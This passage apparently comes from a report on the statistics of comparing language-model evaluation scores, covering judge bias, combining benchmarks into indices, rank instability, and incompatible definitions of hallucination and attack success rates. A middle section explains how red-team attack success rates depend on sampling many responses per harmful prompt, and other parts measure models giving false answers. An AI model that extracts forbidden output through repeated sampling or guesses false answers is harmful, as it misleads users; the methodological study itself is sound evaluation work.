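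An unequal mix can arise without anyone choosing it. Katoch and colleagues analysed MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers to the same question, and found that GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Their estimate implies that the second of two equally good answers would win about 54% of the time. This bias would cancel out if every model appeared equally often in each position, but claude-v1 came second far more often than first, and the reverse was true of llama-13b. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers call it statistically significant but print an interval that includes zero. A missing minus sign on the upper bound would explain the discrepancy.

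Public tables of scores carry the same risk. If A's and B's developers used different harnesses, the shift that Zeng and Papailiopoulos noted would bias the comparison by its full size. At more than 5 points, it would exceed the 4.4 points that a comparison on 500 unpaired items can bear.

### Errors that do not cancel

The link error from a wrong scale factor is proportional to the true difference, so a very rough conversion can be good enough for close comparisons. With 500 unpaired items, the link could more than triple a true difference of 2 points before pooling did any harm. For a true difference of 20 points, pooling does harm once the link overstates the difference by more than about 22%.

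A positive scale factor, even if wrong, cannot reverse a single comparison, but it can change the ranking when the evaluator averages over different kinds of task. For example, suppose that A is 6 points better at programming and B is 4 points better at mathematics, so A leads by 1 point on average. If the link for the mathematics scores doubles every difference, B's lead in mathematics becomes 8 points, and B then leads by 1 point on average.

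Errors that differ from model to model do not cancel, and they can be very large. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models judge answers to MMLU-Pro questions whose correct answers were known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, but the judges put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. All four 95% intervals excluded zero.

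The mathematics errors, 4.9 and 4.1 points, are close to the break-even point for a comparison with 500 unpaired items per rubric. The larger biology error is 17.5 points. At 60% accuracy, adding that judge's raw scores would help only an evaluator with about 30 or fewer items per model on each rubric.

A judge can agree well with human raters overall and still make errors of this kind. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) averaged the scores that six language models gave 860 student essays on four topics. These averages agreed with trained human raters closely enough to count as "substantial" agreement by a common convention. The judges' scores showed a gap of 0.17 points on a five-point scale between two of the topics (p = 0.0003), while the human scores showed no significant difference among the four (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated the essays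 on one topic by 0.15 points on average and underrated those on another by 0.06. Errors that small barely affect agreement across all the essays, but they produced a false finding when the essays were grouped by topic.

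## The links hidden in averages, standard scores and ranks

Leaderboards usually combine several benchmarks into one number without stating a link between them. But adding two scores always implies an exchange rate between their points, and the formula sets that rate if the evaluator doesn't choose it.

Suppose model A scores 80 on one benchmark and 50 on another, and model B scores 70 and 58. A has the higher mean, 65 to 64. But if the standard deviation across all the models on the leaderboard is 20 points on the first benchmark and 5 on the second, A's 10-point lead on the first is 0.5 standard deviations and B's 8-point lead on the second is 1.6. Averaged over the two benchmarks, B is then ahead by 0.55 standard deviations.

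Both calculations use the same four scores but imply different scale factors. A point on the second benchmark is worth one point on the first in the raw mean, and four in the mean of standard scores. A and B tie when it is worth 1.25, so which model is better depends on whether the true scale factor is above or below 1.25, and neither average provides evidence about that.

### Five rules and the links they imply

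In this table, s is a model's score on one benchmark, r is its rank there (1 is best) and m is the number of models. Each rule converts the scores as shown and then averages the results over the benchmarks.

| Rule | Converted score | Implied link | What it discards | Harmless when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | s | A point is worth the same everywhere | How much models usually differ | The evaluator wants the success rate on exactly this mix of tasks |
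| Min-max rescaling | (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | The gap between the worst and best model is worth the same everywhere | The level of the scores and the width of the gap | The extremes are typical of the models and stay fixed |
| Standard score (z-score) | (s − mean) / standard deviation | A standard deviation across models is worth the same everywhere | The level and spread of the scores | The same models took every test, and one ability explains nearly all the spread |
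| Mean rank | r | A place is worth the same everywhere | The size of every lead | Only the order matters and the list of models is fixed |
| Mean win rate | (m − r) / (m − 1) | Beating one more model is worth the same everywhere | The size of every lead | As for mean rank |

If model A beats model B on every benchmark, all five rules rank A above B. When every model has a score on every benchmark, the offsets cancel, and the first three rules differ only in their scale factors.

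The raw mean sometimes needs no link. If both benchmarks report the percentage of tasks completed, A's mean of 65 is its percentage chance of completing a task drawn from an equal mix of the two, and A is the better choice for someone who faces that mix. A link is needed when the benchmarks are meant to measure the same ability, or when one of the scores isn't a success rate.

Benchmarks in an index can also have different weights, but the ranking depends only on each weight multiplied by its scale factor. In a mean of raw scores, a benchmark with a weight of 25% and a standard deviation of 5 points has about as much influence as one with a weight of 6.25% and a standard deviation of 20. Published weights can therefore be a poor guide to which benchmarks affect the ranking most.

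### Links that depend on which models took the test

Suppose the models' scores range from 30 to 90 on the first benchmark and from 45 to 60 on the second. Min-max rescaling then makes one point on the second benchmark worth four points on the first (60/15), and B leads. If we add a model that scores 30 on the first benchmark and 0 on the second because all its answers there were in the wrong format, the second range grows to 60 points. A point is then worth the same on both benchmarks, and A leads, even though the original scores of A and B haven't changed.

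Standard scores are less sensitive to a single extreme result. If the leaderboard had ten models before the failed run, averaging 60 and 52 on the two benchmarks, adding that run would reduce the scale factor from 4 to about 1.3. B would still be narrowly ahead.

Rescaling by the ends of the scale is safer than rescaling by the worst and best models, because adding new models can't change the conversion. For the marks from 1 to 10 in the earlier programming example, each mark becomes (mark − 1)/9, so one mark is worth 11.1 percentage points. This assumes a specific link without using any data.

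Standard scores give the right link if scores on both benchmarks rise linearly with the same ability and the same models took both. The ratio of the standard deviations then equals the ratio of the two slopes, which is the correct scale factor. Noise breaks this equality. Suppose every model has a true accuracy of 95% on a saturated benchmark of 500 questions. Chance alone could give their scores a standard deviation of about one point. With standard scores, one lucky point would then count as much as 20 points on A and B's first benchmark, while in the raw mean it would count as one point.

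Medical researchers use a similar method, the *standardised mean difference*. The Cochrane Handbook, the standard guide to reviews of medical trials, allows reviewers to combine trials that measured the same outcome on different scales. Reviewers divide each trial's difference between treatments by the standard deviation of its patients' scores. The Handbook warns that this method assumes the standard deviations differ because the scales differ, not because one trial's patients were more varied than another's.

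The objection to the method is that this assumption often fails. Suppose a drug lowers pain by 10 points on the same 100-point scale in two trials. One trial recruited similar patients, whose pain scores had a standard deviation of 15. The other took almost anyone, and the standard deviation was 25. The standardised differences are 0.67 and 0.40, so the drug appears to work much better in the first trial even though it lowered pain by the same amount in both.

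On a leaderboard the standard deviation is across models instead of patients, but the same thing can happen. Scores on a hard new benchmark that only the strongest models have taken might have a standard deviation of 3 points, while scores on an older one taken by models of every size might have a standard deviation of 20. A 3-point lead is then one standard deviation on the new benchmark and 0.15 on the old one, partly because different models took the two tests. Calculating both standard deviations from the same reference models removes this problem, but not the problem of noise.

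Public results usually have too many gaps for that. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks and tested how well different ways of combining them predicted the ranking of models on held-out benchmarks. In the broader comparison, averages of standard scores reached a rank correlation of 0.765, compared with 0.799 for fitting a curve to each benchmark and 0.815 for fitting a straight line. When each method used only a selected set of ten benchmarks, standard scores did slightly better than the curves (0.819 to 0.804) for models with at least three scores in that set. So standard scores seem to be a tolerable default for predicting rank order, at least when most models have taken the same tests.

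### How a third model can reverse the first two

Ranks prevent a single benchmark with a very wide spread of scores from dominating the average. They also limit what a developer can gain by training a model on one benchmark's data, which is a way of manipulating the combined ranking that *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses. Under a rank-based rule, extra points count only if they move the model above another.

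The link in ranks depends even more directly on the other models. Suppose A beats B on three of five benchmarks, and then someone adds model C.

| | Order on benchmarks 1–3 | Order on benchmarks 4–5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | A 1.4, B 1.6 |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | B 1.6, A 1.8, C 2.6 |

C loses to B on all five benchmarks, and the scores of A and B are the same as before. But C ranks between them on the last two, which increases B's lead there from one place to two. How much a lead counts under mean rank depends on how many other models fall between the two being compared. A developer who lists five nearly identical versions of a model can push a model ranked just below them down five places.

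Mean win rate has the same weakness. A model ranked r out of m beats m − r others, so its mean win rate is its mean rank reversed and rescaled. The two rules therefore produce the same order if no scores are missing. In the example, adding C leaves A's mean win rate at 60% but raises B's from 40% to 70%.

This happens with real models too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on each MMLU subject by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 came fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

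One way to keep other models from affecting a comparison is to compare each pair separately and favour the model that wins on more of the measures. The results may not form a ranking, however. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two measures to one. Such cycles occurred in 51 subjects.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connected these problems to voting theory, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They adapted Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections. Suppose a rule uses only rankings, must handle every possible set of them and always produces an overall ranking. It then cannot satisfy all three of these conditions:

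- No single task always decides the result.
- A model that wins on every task ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models never depends on a third.

Mean win rate meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured the stability of these averages directly. They calculated the effect of replacing a share of a task's correct answers with random ones. This changes the task's scale factor, shrinking every difference between the models by the same proportion while preserving their order on that task. They then searched for the combination of changes that would alter the overall ranking most, and compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which is how much the order of the models differs between tasks.

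Across seven benchmarks that average scores, rankings were much less stable on the more diverse benchmarks. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could swap ranks was 0.96. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 12% of its model pairs could swap ranks. For OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, diversity was 0.82 and the share was 54%.

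These worst cases allow some scale factors to shrink a hundredfold or more. A milder, more informative version of the test required each task to keep at least half of its correct answers, so the scale factors could change by at most a factor of two relative to one another. Even then, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs could change places, and one model could move 45% of the way along the ranking. Raw means and standard scores often use scale factors that differ by more than a factor of two, as they do for A and B.

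For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt started with the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker ones that would change the order most if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model could move at least halfway along the ranking. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps because they had to fill in missing scores to calculate diversity.

Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Positive scale factors can change the models' overall order only when the tasks rank the models differently, which is also when there is most reason to use several tasks.

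Gordienko and colleagues later showed that comparing models in pairs does produce a consistent ranking when the measures disagree in certain orderly ways. For example, it works if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure favours one point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held for all 57 MMLU subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, so an evaluator can check for it but shouldn't assume it.

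Lin and Lin studied another source of instability, duplicate benchmarks. Under equal weighting, a benchmark that appears twice counts twice, and near-copies have a similar effect. When they added four copies of a benchmark to their collection, models' ranks changed by an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63.

Benchmarks can disagree for reasons other than poor scaling. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the six structures they tried, the one with a general ability and a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers with the smallest error. If that structure is right, some models are better at one benchmark than their general ability would suggest, and no choice of scale factors will make the benchmarks agree.

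### How current indices combine unlike scores

When Zhang and Hardt studied HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), it ranked models by mean win rate. More recent HELM leaderboards, including the long-context leaderboard (Stanford CRFM, 2025) and *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), use mean scores. The project entered maintenance mode in June 2026 (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*), so another change of rule seems unlikely.

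The long-context leaderboard averages five tasks with very long inputs, each scored from 0 to 1. The best score was 0.97 on multiple-choice questions about novels but only 0.176 on summaries of novels, which are scored by word overlap with a reference summary. Across the 11 listed models, the standard deviation is about 0.106 on one question-answering task and 0.021 on summaries, so summaries have about a fifth as much influence on the mean as that task, even though the two have equal weights.

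Applying other rules to the published scores gives these places for the top five models.

| Model | Mean score | Standard scores | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 is far enough ahead that the rule doesn't affect its place. The other four have mean scores between 0.519 and 0.530, and with 100 questions per task, each mean has a standard error of at least 0.014. The data therefore can't reliably separate these four, and their places depend largely on the rule.

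Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted mean of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%. Most components are pass rates or similar scores, and one is the share of cases in which a model avoids giving a false answer. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with a weight of 15%, is the hardest to combine with the rest because its result is an Elo rating, where the gap between two models reflects how often one beats the other.

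Artificial Analysis converts this rating with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. This is an explicit linear link, in which 20 Elo points count as one percentage point. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Here it adds 5 points to the component and 0.75 points to the index, the same as a 5-point lead on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with the same weight. Dividing by 1000 would have doubled the Elo lead's contribution. The company says it uses a fixed range to keep contributions stable over time, but that doesn't establish whether 20 Elo points should count as one percentage point.

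The conversion also makes the category scores hard to compare with one another. In a snapshot from Raschka in *aa intelligence index*, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. This doesn't show that the model is three times as good at knowledge work, because 60% of that score comes from AA-Briefcase, whose scale has a zero point and range set by convention. For example, GPT-5.5 at medium effort gets exactly 25 on AA-Briefcase because Artificial Analysis fixes that model's Elo at 1000.

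The company freezes each model's Elo contribution when the model joins the index, so a model added later can't reverse the order of two existing models as C did. But the published Elo can change afterwards, and Raschka notes that the four category scores may then no longer average to the official total.

The weights are separate from the scale factors and depend on what the index is for. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets weights by how often a profession needs each capability, which gives AA-Briefcase 30% of the finance and accounting index, twice its share of the general index. An accountant could reasonably prefer those weights, but they don't determine whether 20 Elo points should count as much as one point of accuracy.

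The general index also changes over time. A patch in August 2026 replaced the models that grade some answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores with largely the same rankings, much as a common offset would produce. Version 5 was a bigger change. Evaluations that version 5.0.1 no longer includes made up 54% of the version 4.1 weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, and the other evaluations have since moved to new versions. A model's totals before and after the change are therefore on different scales. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) needed to track capability from 2024 to 2026. Because the index is rescaled with each revision, they used item response theory to estimate a common scale from the individual benchmark scores.

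## Scores that share a name but measure different quantities

The averaging rules in the previous section all assume that one score can be converted into the other, even if the evaluator has to guess the conversion. That assumption can fail when two evaluators use the same name, such as "attack success rate" or "hallucination rate", for different quantities, because two models that tie on one quantity can be far apart on the other. When that happens, no formula applied to the published totals will make them comparable.

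Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the missing condition *conceptual coherence*. A comparison is coherent if the two estimands, if known exactly, would be good evidence for the claim. In their medical example, a new treatment can't be judged by comparing its patients' two-year survival rate with other patients' three-year rate. A bigger trial would estimate both rates more precisely, but the comparison would still be meaningless. They also require *measurement validity*, meaning that each score accurately estimates its own estimand. This fails if, for instance, a judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

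### One response or the best of 392

In red teaming, testers try to get a model to do things its developer has forbidden. The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful prompts for which the tester succeeds, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. Testers differ in how many responses they collect for each prompt before deciding whether they succeeded.

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' discussion is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of their own method with a rival. They tested both methods on the same model, with the same judge, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for the rival. For their own method, they collected 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring program to pick the best one, and counted the prompt as a success if the judge accepted that response. For the rival, they collected one response per prompt.

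To see how much this matters, let p be the chance that a single response to a given prompt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If K responses are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 0.98. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries is therefore almost certain to count as a success under the first rule and almost certain to count as a failure under the second. (The formula assumes that the scoring program always finds a successful response if there is one. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments, using the scoring program instead of the judge to pick the response lowered the rate only modestly.)

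So the two published rates don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would have been fairer to give the rival method 392 scored attempts too.

### Why the totals cannot be converted

The formula applies to one prompt, but the published rate of 0.31 is an average over many prompts with different values of p, so an evaluator can't put 0.31 in place of p. The average isn't enough to work out the best-of-K rate, as these three invented models show.

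| Model | Chance that one response succeeds | Success rate, one response | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% on a fifth of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Y | 20% on every prompt | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Z | 5% on every prompt | 5% | 40% | 92% |

X and Y score the same on single responses but differ by 80 points on the best of 50 responses. Z appears four times as safe as X under one scoring rule but more than four times as unsafe under the other.

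A method with a single-response rate of 20% could have a best-of-50 rate anywhere from 20% to almost 100%. If all 392 responses to a prompt had the same chance of success, a method with a best-of-392 rate of 89% could have a single-response rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 89%. The rival's 31% is inside that range, so we can't tell from the published figures which method would do better on a single response.

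Real models show the same pattern. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 study with 100 prompts, collecting 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-response rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate varied much more. Under some settings, the chance of success fell for many prompts and rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. Those changes roughly cancelled in the single-response rate but not in the best-of-49 rate, because a small chance of success on each response becomes a much larger chance of at least one success in 49 responses.

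The scoring rule can also make a baseline look weak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods, allowing about 50 responses per prompt, with a baseline of one response per unaltered prompt. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best method scored 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues resampled responses to the same 160 unaltered prompts 50 times, the success rate was 0.83. Many of the 17 methods had scored below 0.6 on this model. The two studies' judges weren't identical and their sampling settings may have differed, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the best method's lead over the baseline could have come from the extra responses.

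The choice of prompts can also change the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had filed under political activities, a category with a reported success rate above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A rate calculated from these prompts partly measures how often a model answers ordinary questions about politics, which most people would not call a safety failure.

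Either counting rule can be appropriate, depending on the threat. For a person who can retry freely and will recognise a harmful answer, the best-of-K rate is relevant, with K set to the number of tries that person would make. For a service that suspends accounts after a few refused requests, K should be small. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down the threat first and deriving the estimand from it. The papers they reviewed often defined the rate ambiguously and left its calculation out of the accompanying code, so many published rates can't be matched to a threat afterwards. Even the label "Top-1" refers to different counting rules in different papers.

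### Hallucination rates with different denominators

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. The numerator of a "hallucination rate" is usually the number of wrong answers, but evaluators use different denominators. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and declines 20%. Model B answers 30% correctly and 25% wrongly, and declines 45%.

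| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20% | 25% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 25% | 45% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 50% | 36% |

A is better on the first two measures and worse on the third.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined only 1%. OpenAI points out that a leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. As a share of the questions not answered correctly, the two models' error rates would be 33% and 99%. Both measures rank these models in the same order, but comparing one model's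 26% on the first measure with another model's 33% on the second would be misleading because the denominators differ.

The third measure comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall. The company divides the number of incorrect answers by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe this as the share of incorrect guesses when the model doesn't know the answer. This is useful because it separates a model's tendency to guess from how much it can recall.

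However, the separation is incomplete. Suppose B learns to answer some of the questions it used to decline, so that it now answers 40% correctly and 25% wrongly, and declines 35%. It makes no new mistakes, but its rate rises from 36% to 42% because the denominator has shrunk. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions. A's covers the 40% that it failed to answer correctly, while B's, before the change, covered 70%, which probably included many easier ones.

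In late 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rates for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or about 69% of those it did not answer correctly. Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

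These calculations work because the company publishes more than one total for each model. In general,

wrong answers per question = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy),

where the hallucination rate is Artificial Analysis' version. An evaluator who has both numbers can convert exactly, with no link to estimate. With the rate alone, the evaluator has only an upper limit. Argon's 4%, for example, means that it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly.

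The same formula can expose a mistaken definition. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", and gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. These add up to 142%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. With Artificial Analysis' denominator, the incorrect answers are 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of the total. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 in the same article, so the article probably reported the right numbers but defined the rate incorrectly.

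Even under one company's definition, scores from before and after version 1.1 of the benchmark are not comparable. That version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

### The same puzzles with different software

Two scores can use the same tasks and scoring rule but different harnesses, the software through which a model works on the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, may test a model with either of two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving the model's reasoning between moves and compressing long histories.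 ARC Prize says that the two "answer different evaluation questions" and that it reports their results separately.

The next table combines scores from three sources. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is so far above the standard score that it was presumably obtained with an adapter. The scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

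| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness and trails it by 2 with adapters. Someone who compared GPT-6.2 Astra's adapter score with Fable 5.2's standard score would conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra was 19 points ahead.

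It would be hard to correct that comparison by linking the two harnesses' scores. The gap between the harnesses is nearly three times as large for Argon as for Fable, so it can't be treated as a constant offset. It also varies with reasoning effort for a single model. When ARC Prize raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum, its standard score rose from 38.6% to 62.7%, while its adapter score rose only from 98.4% to 98.6%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports an adapter score of 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Because the adapter scores are all close to the maximum, they also give very little information about how far apart the models would be on the standard harness.

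Many news reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared its 99.9%, scored with an adapter, with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage made this comparison. GPT-6 Astra was still clearly better on the standard harness, where it scored 62.7%, but its lead there was 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI disputes that the standard harness is the right test of its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and compressing its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replies that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. They also disagree about whether ARC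 Prize had used an older interface that lacked some features.

Both scores measure something useful. A company choosing which product to buy will run the model with its developer's features switched on, so it should care more about the adapter score. The standard score is better for judging how much of the result depends on the model itself, though even a common interface may suit some models more than others. It is a mistake to average the two scores or to fill gaps in one column with scores from the other.

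*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8. The 15-point difference came from different evaluation harnesses.

### Rescoring from item-level records

The usual remedy is to recompute the totals using one scoring rule in place of the original ones, which is often possible if the evaluator has a record of every question and every attempt.

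For attack success rates, suppose the record for one prompt contains n responses, of which c succeeded. The chance that K responses drawn at random from the n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. If one response out of 50 succeeded, the single-response rate for that prompt is 2%, the best-of-10 rate is 20% and the best-of-50 rate is 100%. Averaging over prompts gives the total under whichever rule the evaluator prefers.

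This works only for K up to n, so a record of one response can't supply a best-of-392 rate. An evaluator who wants to pool three sources with 1, 10 and 50 responses per prompt must compare single-response rates or collect more responses. The sources must also have kept all the responses or the judge's verdict on each one. If a study saved only the response its scoring program picked, nobody can recover the single-response rate. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logged data were not detailed enough for their reanalysis.

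Hallucination rates need less detail. Labeling each response as correct, partial, incorrect or declined is enough to calculate every version. The labels also make it possible to compare how often A and B guessed on the questions that neither answered correctly, which can't be calculated from totals. This comparison avoids the problem of each model having a different set of questions in the denominator.

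Every Eval Ever, the public store of results mentioned earlier, is an attempt to make such records routine. It launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. By May, according to Batzner and colleagues, it held more than 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks that had been using 31 reporting formats. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the sampling settings, and whether a higher score is better. Software converts the logs of three common harnesses into this format. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the store keeps both so users can look for the reason in the recorded settings.

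The question-by-question file is optional, however, and contributors can leave out settings they don't know. This was deliberate, because a stricter standard would have excluded many existing results. As a result, much of the store may be detailed enough to show that two scores differ in meaning, but not to fix the difference. *Evaluation Cards*, a related reporting tool, adds a signal for whether scores are comparable and covers 101,843 results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* goes further and argues that detailed records should be a normal part of publication. Its archive, OpenEval, has 10 million responses to 155,000 test items.

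Records are least helpful when the harness differs. An evaluator can regrade a saved response. But a log of GPT-6.2 Astra playing a game on the standard harness shows only the moves it made there, and it might have made different moves if its earlier reasoning had been available. Evaluators can use the records to find runs that used the same harness and compare those. To compare any other pair, they have to rerun at least one of the models.

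## Linking LLM judges through shared responses and human labels

Two judges can grade the same saved responses, which gives much more evidence about how their scores are related than a few shared models do. If people also grade some of the responses, the evaluator can estimate how far each judge's scores are from the human scores, which are usually the primary scores.

### Judges that are stricter than others

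The simplest way for two judges to differ is in severity. An additive model gives each judge its own offset:

score = quality of the response + judge's offset + chance variation.

If two judges grade the same 200 responses and their averages are 7.5 and 6.9, the second is 0.6 marks stricter. Adding 0.6 to its scores puts both judges on one scale.

A fixed offset can't hold everywhere on a scale that stops at 10. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, avoids this problem by working with log-odds. For a pass-or-fail rubric, it is

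log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − severity,

where P is the chance that the judge passes the response, ability belongs to the model, difficulty to the question and severity to the judge. Raising the severity by one unit lowers a 50% chance of passing to 27%, but lowers a 90% chance only to 77%. For a rating scale, the chance of one mark divided by the chance of the mark below it takes the place of P / (1 − P), and the right-hand side also subtracts a threshold for that step.

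*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) tested how much judges' severity matters. Twelve language models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10. Some judges were much stricter than others, but correcting for this barely changed the ranking. Removing an estimated offset for each judge gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.993 with the original and moved no model more than one place. Converting each judge's marks to standard scores gave a correlation of 0.979 and moved no model more than two places. Calculating Elo ratings from the same marks changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.755.

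The design explains much of this result, because the same judges graded every model, except that no model graded itself. A model that grades one mark more strictly than another avoids its own strict marks, but this raises its score relative to the other's by only 1/11 of a mark.

Severity matters much more when the judges grade different models. Suppose one judge grades models A and C, and another grades B and C. If the second judge gives C's responses 0.6 marks less than the first does, the evaluator can add 0.6 to B's score before comparing it with A's.

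### Errors that differ from model to model

Severity models assume that a judge is equally strict with every model. To see what happens when it isn't, take a judge that decides whether each attack on a model succeeded. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of the responses and contribute TPR × a to the judge's total. Failures make up the rest and contribute FPR × (1 − a). So

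expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a.

This is a linear link between the true rate and the judge's score. If two models have the same TPR and FPR, the shared offset cancels when their scores are subtracted, and the difference in judge scores equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.

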